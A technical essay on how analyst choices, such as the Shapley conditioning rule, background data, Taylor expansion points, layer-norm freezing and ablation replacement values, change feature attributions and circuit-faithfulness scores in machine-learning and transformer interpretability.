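The rules differ only when feature 2 alone is known. The marginal rule then still draws feature 1 at random, which averages to 0. Under the conditional rule, a feature 2 of 1 means that feature 1 must be 1 as well. With two features there are two orders, so each score is the average of two differences:

$$\text{Marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

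$$\text{Conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$$

Both pairs add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the same example with features that are 0 or 1.

Under the marginal rule, the model does not rely on feature 2, but under the conditional rule it does. This reversal is serious if feature 2 is a protected attribute. For example, a lender's model might use only an applicant's district, in a town where each district houses one ethnic group. The marginal rule gives ethnicity no attribution, so the lender passes the audit. The conditional rule gives ethnicity half the attribution, but it would do the same if another lender's model used ethnicity and ignored the district, so it doesn't distinguish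 between the two lenders.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal rule true to the model and the conditional rule true to the data.

The best argument for the marginal rule is causal. Janzing and colleagues treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find the effect of one input, you set it by hand. Setting the district field on a form doesn't change the ethnicity field, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution, as the marginal rule assumes. This argument doesn't depend on how district and ethnicity are related in the world.

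Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to the conditional rule. The obvious way to estimate it is to average the model's output over patients in the data who match the one being explained on the known features. But if no other patient shares any of that patient's measurements, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the analyst must then choose how near, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores changed with that choice. They also trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and the conditional rule gave credit to the other seven.

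Janzing and colleagues also tested the rules on linear models, where the marginal rule came closer to the correct scores. They defined the correct score as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which Chen and colleagues show is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The test therefore could not have favoured the conditional rule.

The argument for the conditional rule starts with the unrealistic inputs that the marginal rule creates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Drawing the third feature at random almost always breaks that relation, so the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data.

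Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that the marginal rule can produce wrong explanations. They generated data with 20 features, all close to 0 or all close to 1, except in the 1% of points that were outliers, where the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. The marginal rule's explanations didn't in about a quarter of cases with little noise and two-thirds with the most noise, because mixing values from different rows had created new outliers. The conditional rule made far fewer errors, but Frye and colleagues could sample from the true distributions, which an analyst with real data has to estimate.

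In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed. Frye and colleagues count this against the marginal rule because it can make a biased model look fair. The zero may still be accurate, if the network no longer uses the sex field and infers the same information from other fields.

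Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the use, and give an example favoring each. For loan applicants, they ranked features by their scores and set the top ones to their average values. Using the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, which was guaranteed because the model was linear in the log odds. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it also credited genes that the model had skipped. Applying the marginal rule to a different model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes, worked about as well and took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

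Kumar and colleagues are more critical and call the choice a catch-22. Besides the estimation problem, they show that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose $f = 3a + 4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent, have mean 0 and both equal 1 for the input being explained. Their scores are 3 and 4. If the analyst also lists $c$, an exact copy of $b$, then $b$ and $c$ get 2 each and $a$ becomes the most important feature, although the model is the same. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore give different results because one included a redundant column.

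How the analyst encodes a feature can also change its Shapley value. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), replacing exact ages with age ranges made the contribution of age negligible for a 22-year-old, for whom it had been prominent.

The two rules measure different things. For most audits of a particular model, I expect the marginal rule to be closer to what people mean when they say the model "uses" a feature.

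That rule can't show whether a model reaches the same decisions through a proxy, so an auditor worried about proxies needs to use the conditional rule or check directly how the inputs correlate with the protected attribute.

Reports often leave the rule unstated. The inventors of SHAP, the popular software package for Shapley values, defined its scores with the conditional rule but approximated them with the marginal one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as standard, yet most methods in the package use the marginal one. A reader therefore can't tell from "We used SHAP" how the absent features were handled.

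### How many background rows

Under the marginal rule, the analyst still has to choose the background data. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as negligible if the two have similar distributions. A deliberately different background, however, changes the scores. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares each anomaly with similar records instead of random ones. For a medical clinic, this cut the variation in scores between anomalies by about 36% with three versions of SHAP, while results for a retail store were mixed. Lower variation is not necessarily an improvement, because the new background also changes the question from why the anomaly differs from a typical hour to why it differs from similar hours.

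Analysts also rarely use all the data, because every extra row means more runs of the model. According to *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), SHAP's documentation suggests 100 random rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much the explanations depend on which 100 rows are drawn. They kept the model and the case fixed, drew five backgrounds, and compared the resulting explanations in pairs.

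The effect varied greatly between datasets. These figures are for one type of neural network:

| Dataset | Cases explained | Cases where the five runs disagreed on the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% |

Explanations could vary between runs even when the network was confident in its prediction. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. Scores usually changed only a little, but many features had similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them. It is therefore safer to report the rough size of a feature's contribution than to report which feature ranked first.

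Using more background rows reduced the disagreement between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs produced different top-three features in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all the training data brought the disagreement to about zero. On German Credit, some disagreement remained even then, at around 9–13% for the neural networks. That dataset's 16 features have 65,536 possible subsets, and the software sampled at most 1,024 of them.

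Summarising the data by cluster centres can reduce computation and gives nearly the same explanation on every run, but that explanation may differ from the one the full training data gives. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations from cluster centres had different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for random rows. The cluster centres form a different background, so the method explains the prediction relative to a different baseline. Getting the same result from repeated runs is therefore poor evidence that the background was a good one.

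### Choosing the background to hide bias

If random draws of background data can change the ranking, someone who wants a particular ranking can look for a draw that produces it. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows how a company could do this in a fairness audit without altering its model.

In their scenario, the auditor has the model's outputs for everyone in the company's data and sees that one group, say women, gets lower scores than men. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features. To check, the auditor averages Shapley values over pairs of people, with women as the cases to explain and men as the background. These averages add up to the gap between the groups, and if sex accounted for a large share of it, the model would be blocked. For privacy reasons, the company sends only a sample from each group.

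The company samples the women honestly but gives each man $j$ a weight $\omega_j$, which sets his chance of selection. It chooses the weights to minimise

$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j\,\hat\Phi_s(z_j) + \lambda\,W(\omega)$$

where $\hat\Phi_s(z_j)$ is the score for sex when man $j$ is the only background row, and $\beta$ is the sign of the honest score, so that minimising the sum pushes the score towards zero. $W$ measures how far the weighted distribution of model outputs is from the true one. A large $\lambda$ keeps the sample inconspicuous, and a small one allows more manipulation.

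The attack works only if sex interacts with other features in the model. In a linear model, switching from male to female changes the output by the same amount for every pair, so the choice of men doesn't affect the score for sex. Suppose instead that the model gives men 10 extra points only if they rent their home. For a woman who rents, sex then scores −10 against a man who rents and −5 against a man who owns. The company can therefore bring the score for sex closer to zero by sending more owners, choosing ones whose outputs resemble those of the renters it leaves out.

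Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200, on four datasets covering reoffending, income, bank marketing and crime in US communities. The median attack cut the sensitive feature's score by about 90% on the reoffending and marketing data, and by about 50% on the other two. In one income example, gender went from having the most negative score to the sixth most negative. Redrawing the sample many times and keeping the best draw reduced the score less in the same computing time.

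The auditor used two statistical tests to compare the outputs in each sample with those for the whole group. The tests raised false alarms on at most 5% of honest samples, but they consistently failed to detect the fraud. They failed partly because the company ran the same tests first and kept only attacks that usually passed. Also, the tests compared only outputs, and two groups of men can have the same outputs but differ in how many rent. An auditor who picked the rows at random, instead of letting the company pick them, would prevent this attack.

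Laberge and colleagues attacked only marginal Shapley values, and they leave open whether a similar attack works on conditional Shapley values. They targeted one sensitive feature at a time and have only preliminary results for targeting several at once.

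## Choosing the point around which a network is expanded

Shapley values need many runs of the model. A cheaper approach replaces the model with a straight-line approximation, which is easy to divide into contributions. This approximation is a first-order Taylor expansion, and the analyst has to pick the point to build it around, the expansion centre. For a function $g$ of one variable and a centre $\tilde u$, it is

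$$g(u) \approx g(\tilde u) + g'(\tilde u)\,(u - \tilde u)$$

The function $g(u) = u^2$ equals 16 at $u = 4$. Its slope at 3 is 6, so a first-order expansion around 3 gives 9 + 6 × 1 = 15. Its slope at 1 is 2, so expanding around 1 gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The remainder, the part of the output that the expansion misses, is 1 for the centre at 3 and 9 for the centre at 1.

With several inputs, each input has its own term, the slope times the distance from the centre, and analysts use these terms as attributions. Integrated gradients works similarly, but it averages the slope along a path, while a Taylor expansion measures it only at the centre. The terms therefore need not add up to the change in output. For $f = ab$ at (3, 2), where the output is 6:

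| Centre | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Moving the centre from (1, 0) to (0, 1) reverses the ranking, as it did for integrated gradients. The centre (0, 0) gives no credit to either input, because the slope of a product is zero where both factors are zero.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) expand the network around a root point, an input where the output is zero. They call the root the "one free variable" of the approach. A good root lacks the object that the classifier detected but otherwise differs as little as possible from the original input. For a photograph of a building, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred.

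Finding the nearest root of a whole network is slow and can fail, so Montavon and colleagues expand one neuron at a time. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The procedure starts at the output, whose relevance is its own value. For each neuron with some relevance, the analyst finds inputs that would bring its relevance to zero, expands around them, and passes the resulting terms to the layer below. Each neuron in that layer adds up the terms it receives, and the process repeats down to the pixels.

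Even a single neuron has many roots. The neuron $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 3 when its inputs are (2, 1), and three common rules divide the 3 differently:

| Rule | Root | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero root, which gives gradient times input | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| $w^2$ rule, which takes the nearest root | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| $z^+$ rule, which moves only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |

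The scores in every row add up to 3 with no remainder, but the score of $x_2$ can be negative, positive or zero. A negative score seems natural because raising $x_2$ lowers the output. The $w^2$ rule gives a positive score because its root has $x_2 = 1.6$, and lowering $x_2$ from there to the input's value of 1 raises the output.

Montavon and colleagues wanted non-negative scores that add up to the output, which rules out the zero root here. They noted that many maps meet both conditions, including one that gives all the relevance to the first pixel. They chose among the remaining rules by the kind of input: $w^2$ for inputs that can take any value, $z^+$ for inputs that cannot be negative, and a variant called $z^{\mathcal B}$ for pixels with a fixed range. But the kind of input does not identify a single root, since all three roots in the table are valid for a neuron that takes only non-negative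 inputs.

The rules were tested on a small network that detects a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large fraction of the output. Expanding it layer by layer kept the total, but the maps were blurred under both rules. They lined up well with the digits under the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule, but not quite under the $w^2$ rule.

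Deep Taylor decomposition also gave a theoretical basis to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose inventors had chosen their rules mostly by heuristics. For non-negative inputs, the $z^+$ rule is the same as an LRP rule that passes relevance only along positive contributions, so anyone who uses that rule implicitly chooses a root. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) groups LRP with gradient times input as methods with an implicitly fixed reference point.

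An analyst can also estimate the root from data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls the choice of root "of critical importance" and discusses removing only the part of the input that predicts the target. Suppose one sensor reads a signal plus noise, a second reads only the noise, and the model subtracts the second from the first. With a signal of 3 and noise of 2, the readings are 5 and 2. A root at zero gives the sensors scores of 5 and −2. A root at (2, 2), which keeps the noise and removes the signal, gives them 3 and 0. The model uses the second sensor, but that sensor carries no information about the signal on its own. The two sets of scores differ in much the same way as those from the marginal and conditional rules for Shapley values.

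### Constant roots and moving roots

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions where the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is exact if the root, the point around which the network is expanded, is in the same region as the input. If the root is in a different region, the gradient there may differ greatly from the gradient at the input. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved that expanding the network layer by layer does not enlarge the region where a root is valid.

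Their next result concerns roots that stay put when the input changes slightly. In one dimension, the relevance of a neuron with activation $a$ is a slope times $a - \tilde a$, where $\tilde a$ is the root. To pass relevance down a layer, the method takes the derivative of this product. If $\tilde a$ is constant, the derivative is just the slope. Repeating the step multiplies the slopes of successive layers, and by the chain rule that product is the ordinary gradient of the network. The result is

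$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x)$$

plus the relevance at the root, which is zero for a true root. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. With $\tilde x = 0$, this is gradient times input. The roots in all the hidden layers have dropped out, so choosing them carefully makes no difference. This also undercuts one reason for working layer by layer, which was to get something less noisy than the gradient.

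If the root moves with the activation, the derivative contains an extra factor, $1 - \tilde a'(a)$, where $\tilde a'(a)$ is the rate at which the root changes with the activation. The theory doesn't limit this rate, so an analyst can choose it to make the relevance passed down large, small or negative. Sixt and Landgraf therefore conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

That conclusion applies to the theory when no further restrictions are added. In practice, people use only a few rules, and requiring non-negative scores with a fixed total excludes many explanations. Even so, the common rules can give the same score different signs, as in the small neuron above.

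Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the rules put their roots, using a random three-layer network with ten inputs. They compared the gradients at 1,000 inputs with those at the corresponding roots, which the theory requires to match. With the $\gamma$ rule, an adjustable rule that favours positive weights, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of roots. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output at the root was identical to its output at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. These results disprove a general guarantee, but because the network was untrained, they don't show how often roots fall outside the input's linear region in a trained model. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

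A second experiment used a network trained to answer questions about pictures of simple shapes, which it did with 93.47% accuracy. Earlier work had found that maps from the $z^+$ rule highlighted the right object in this task. Sixt and Landgraf also computed maps for a wrong answer, and these looked almost the same as the maps for the correct one, although changing the question did change the map. The maps therefore could not show what counted in favour of one answer over another. This is partly because the $z^+$ rule multiplies together many matrices without negative entries, and such products quickly converge to nearly the same pattern whatever the starting relevance.

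*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), whose writers include all five developers of deep Taylor decomposition, answers a related criticism but not these proofs. Critics had rejected some LRP rules because the maps barely changed when a network's upper layers were given random weights. The paper argues that this test should not be used to rank methods. Maps of pure noise do well on it, and randomising a layer leaves much of a network intact. In ResNet-34, an image classifier whose connections skip over layers, class scores before and after randomising one layer were strongly correlated. Features that the lower layers ignore, such as the surface of a lake, should also remain irrelevant after the upper layers are randomised. LRP did better than gradient methods in a test that covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches.

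These are good reasons not to expect a completely different map, but they explain less well why a trained network's map hardly changes when the class being explained changes. Sixt and Landgraf discuss a more practical response, which is to use $z^+$ in the convolutional layers and the zero-root rule in the final layers. This makes the maps depend on the chosen class again. The combination works partly because convolutional layers mix little information between distant parts of an image, so it may not suit other networks.

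### Jet expansions and the remainder

Deep Taylor decomposition divides a network's output among its inputs. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, also use Taylor expansions, but divide the output among the paths through the network's layers. A jet is a Taylor polynomial treated as a function of its centre, and its order is the highest power it contains.

In a transformer, each block reads the residual stream. If the first block adds $x_2$ to an initial vector $x_1$, the next block computes some nonlinear function $f(x_1 + x_2)$, which does not split neatly into a part for each. Chen, Xu and colleagues expand $f$ around each part separately and take a weighted average:

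$$f\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\, J^k\! f(x_i) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $J^k f(x_i)$ is the polynomial of order $k$ around the centre $x_i$, evaluated at the full sum. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add to 1. The resulting terms become the centres for the next block, so $L$ blocks produce $2^L$ paths from input to output.

The function $u^2$ shows how much the weights matter. Let $u = 3 + 1$, with one path contributing the 3 and another the 1. The first-order expansions around 3 and 1, evaluated at $u = 4$, give 15 and 7.

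| Weights on 3 and 1 | Term for 3 | Term for 1 | Remainder | Share of the first path in the explained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 68% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 95% |
| 1 and 0 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest either fixing the weights or optimising them to shrink the remainder. In this example, the remainder is smallest when the second path gets no credit. But the second path does matter, because removing the 1 would reduce the output from 16 to 9.

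Expanding to a higher order does not solve the problem. The second-order polynomial of $u^2$ is exact around any centre, so both expansions give 16 and the remainder is zero for all weights. The first path's share equals its weight, so an analyst could report 50% or 95% with a perfect fit. The exact calculation is $9 + 6 + 1$, where the 6 depends on both paths.

A small remainder is desirable because it means that the terms nearly reproduce the output at this input, rather than leaving much of it unexplained. But it is not evidence that the expansion has divided the output correctly among the paths. To test that, the analyst has to change a path and check whether the output changes as predicted.

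The logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to the residual stream partway through, is a zeroth-order jet. Its only centre is the intermediate stream $h_l$, and a zeroth-order polynomial is just the function's value at its centre:

$$\text{LogitLens}_l = J^0 v(h_l) = v(h_l)$$

where $v$ converts a stream into logits. Everything that later layers do goes into the remainder. A first-order version adds a linear estimate of how their changes to the stream affect the logits. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that higher orders gave more meaningful readings for GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model on which the ordinary logit lens works poorly.

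Across 100 sentences, the logits from the expansions often had a cosine similarity close to 1 with those of the GPT models tested, meaning that the two lists of scores were nearly proportional. The researchers also removed some components that their paths had picked out in another model, OLMo-7B. Removing an attention head associated with mathematics and LaTeX lowered the relevant logit by 0.157. Removing a head associated with phrases such as "into account" lowered the relevant logit by only 0.0001. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the second is too small to show that the head matters much. The researchers suggest that other components may do the same job, and that they had examined only some of the paths.

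They acknowledge that the expansions are not unique and are not meant to approximate the network in a strict sense. The remainder need not vanish as the order increases, and they advise tuning both the order and the method of choosing weights.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, which takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once with a first-order expansion. For a component with activation $a$ and an outcome measure $m$, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of copying in the corrupted activation is

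$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

Attribution patching needs one forward pass on each of the clean and corrupted prompts, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. It expands the network around the clean run. To estimate the effect of restoring a clean activation, an analyst can instead take the gradient at the corrupted run.

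The choice of expansion point matters most where attention is saturated. An attention head scores the earlier tokens and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, the weight on the first is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. If $s$ is 8 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5.

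| Where the analyst measures the slope | Estimated change in the weight | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | −0.003 | −0.500 |
| Corrupted run | −2.000 | −0.500 |
| Average over five points in between | −0.500 | −0.500 |

The curve is almost flat around the clean run, so the head looks irrelevant when the network is expanded there. Expanding around the corrupted run gives an estimate that is four times too large and exceeds any change possible for a weight between 0 and 1.

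Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed AtP*, which corrects for two causes of such missed components. To handle saturated attention, it recomputes the softmax exactly after changing a query or key, the vectors that determine the scores, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, that gives the correct change of −0.500 in the weight. A component can also be missed when its direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, because a small error in either can hide it. To reduce this problem, AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at different layers and averages the absolute values of the results. In tests on language models of up to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching already beat the other fast approximations to activation patching, and AtP* improved on it significantly. AtP* can still miss components, so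 the paper also provides a way to bound the probability that it does.

Another fix avoids choosing a single centre. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. The combined method averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, much like the last row of the table. In GPT-2 small, the circuits found with and without integrated gradients both overlapped heavily with circuits from earlier patching experiments. However, the circuits found with integrated gradients were more faithful, meaning that they better preserved the full model's behaviour when the researchers ablated everything else. A circuit can therefore contain most of the expected components and still leave out connections that matter.

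The choice of outcome measure can make the clean run unusable as the expansion point. Some analysts use KL divergence to measure how far a patch moves the model's predictions from those of the clean run. This divergence is zero at the clean run and never negative, so its slope there is zero. A first-order expansion around the clean run therefore gives every component a score of zero, regardless of the component's effect on the predictions.

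### Holding normalisation and attention fixed

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to a logit through the unembedding, as in the sum for "Mary" and "John" earlier. That sum holds only if the scale of layer normalisation is fixed, because layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, which depends on every component. Analysts usually freeze the divisor at its value in the run being explained. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) describes holding the variance constant as a common workaround.

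Freezing the divisor is a choice about which parts of the network to expand, and it can change the conclusion. Suppose one head adds (3, 0) to the stream and another adds (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4), with length 5. The normalisation divides by this length, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result, 3/5 = 0.6.

| Method | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen divisor | 0.6 | 0 |
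| Gradient times contribution, with the divisor free to change | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| Change when the head is present instead of absent | 0.6 | −0.4 |

With a frozen divisor, the second head appears to do nothing, even though it lowers the logit by making the whole stream longer. The gradient captures that effect but understates the effect of the first head. Freezing the divisor at another value, such as its average over many prompts, would multiply all the scores for this prompt by the same number and leave their ranking unchanged. The decision to freeze the divisor therefore matters more here than the value chosen, though comparisons between prompts can depend on both.

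The gradient scores in the table add up to zero, not 0.6. Their sum is always zero for a pure normalisation, because doubling the whole stream doesn't change the result. *XAI for Transformers* (2022), by Montavon, Müller and others, found that gradient times input doesn't preserve the total in transformers, and proposed LRP rules for normalisation and attention.

One rule for attention holds the attention weights fixed and passes relevance only through the information that the head copies. *AttnLRP* (2024), which derives its rules within the deep Taylor framework, also expands the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP first splits the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two, so half goes to the attention weights. Holding the weights fixed leaves out why the head attended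 where it did, but expanding the softmax brings back the problem of saturation.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices in the language model BERT. It correlated each word's attribution score with how much the output changed when that word was masked. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 with fixed attention weights and 0.22 with the softmax expanded. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. But when words were removed in order of their scores, expanding the softmax did slightly better on the short sentences, so the preferred method depends partly on the test.

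They also found that the equal split depends on how a programmer groups a multiplication. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Computing $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. For two small image classifiers that computed the same function and differed only in this grouping, the scores had a correlation of 0.79.

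## Choosing what replaces an ablated component

A Taylor expansion estimates how the output would change if a component's activation changed. An ablation makes the change and measures the result, so it has no approximation error. But the replacement value the analyst chooses can determine whether the component looks important.

### Two components with opposite rankings

Suppose a model's score is the sum of the outputs of two components, A and B. A outputs either 3 or 5, and B outputs either −2 or 2, with each value equally common. On the prompt we want to explain, A outputs 5 and B outputs 2, so the score is 7.

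| Replacement | A becomes | Cost of losing A | B becomes | Cost of losing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| The component's mean | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Its value in the opposite case | 3 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

A matters more than twice as much as B under zero ablation, but only half as much under the other two methods. The ranking reverses because A always contributes at least 3, which zero ablation removes and the other methods leave mostly or entirely in place. Switching from the mean to the opposite case doubles both effects, so the ranking stays the same.

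Zero ablation is right for finding what the score would be with A's output removed entirely. But if we want to know what distinguishes the upper case from the lower one, A's average of 4 is irrelevant because it is present in both cases.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ its output on the partner minus its output on the original. Replacing the output with $v$ then has the dose

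$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component alone, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0 for both components, and replacement with the value from the opposite case has a dose of −1 for both. Zero ablation has a dose of 0 for B but −4 for A. Using it to compare the components therefore sets a mild change to B against one that pushes A far outside its natural range.

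The dose given to one component can also change the apparent role of another. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers varied the dose to those neurons and measured the contributions of later parts of the network. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 responded reliably, and straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted those at two others fairly well. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B worked against the correct verdict in the normal model (−2.1) but supported it at a strong enough dose (+3.9). The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the straight lines can't predict the effect of a dose of −4.

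### What each replacement removes

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What remains or comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the component wrote | Nothing, but zero may be a value the later layers never normally receive |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is the same across the set |
| Resample | The component's output on another prompt | Whatever is particular to this prompt | The shared part, plus information about the other prompt |
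| Noise | The original plus random noise | Some of the information, depending on the strength of the noise | A blurred version of the original |
| Optimal | A constant fitted to keep the model's predictions close to the originals | Everything that depends on the prompt | Whatever constant suits the later layers best |

The information that mean ablation removes depends on which prompts the analyst averages over. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. The next word in each of those sentences should still be a name, so the average keeps that information and removes only the identity of the name. An average over ordinary web text would remove both.

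Resampling is noisier than mean ablation. If the analyst draws the other prompt at random, half the draws in the example return the value A already had. The average change in the score is then 1 for A and 2 for B, the same as with mean ablation. But if the analyst averages the squared change, resampling gives 2 for A and 8 for B, while mean ablation gives 1 and 4, because squaring gives more weight to large changes.

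Adding random noise with a mean of zero to a component leaves the sum unchanged on average. The average squared change equals the variance of the noise, so noise of equal strength makes A and B look equally important whatever they do. Researchers often add noise to the input word vectors instead. Some also use "noise" to mean replacing the component's output with a random draw that has its usual mean and spread, which removes all information about the prompt.

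### Seven studies with seven methods

The replacement value is one of several settings in an ablation experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- the granularity of the parts, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a node, an edge or a whole path
- the replacement value
- the token positions at which to replace it
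- the direction, which is either removing information from a normal run or restoring it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

A node is a component's entire output. An edge is the connection from one component to another, so replacing it changes only what that later component receives. A path is a chain of edges from input to output. Paths are the most precise option, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

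Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of language models, and no two had used the same method.

| Subject of the study | Parts | Unit replaced | Replacement | Token positions | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Resample | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Resample | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| Indirect objects | Heads | Node for testing, path for discovery | Mean | Specific | Remove the rest |
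| Automated circuit discovery | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Resample | All | Remove the rest |
| Python documentation | Heads | Node | Resample | All for testing, specific for discovery | Restore the circuit |
| Comparing years | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | All | Remove the rest |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | Specific | Remove the rest |

Both kinds of experiment in the last column test whether the circuit behaves like the full model, but removing the rest of the model is the stricter test. When the analyst restores the circuit's nodes in a corrupted run, the restored information can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Replacing every edge outside the circuit in a normal run prevents this.

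### One circuit scored above 100% and below 0%

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit. Faithfulness here is the logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, as a percentage of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They had replaced nodes with their means, distinguished between token positions, and used about seven sentences per template to calculate each mean. Each of these changes moved the score:

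| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the mean | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the answer second | Higher than for sentences that mention it first |
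| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, so researchers who had started with one of those combinations would probably have rejected the circuit. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name by a larger margin than the whole model does, because some part of the model outside the circuit normally reduces that margin.

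Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so of these combinations, the test of edges at those positions matches their claim best. It gave a median well above 100%, which makes 87% a poor summary of how closely the circuit matches the model, though it doesn't show that the heads are the wrong ones.

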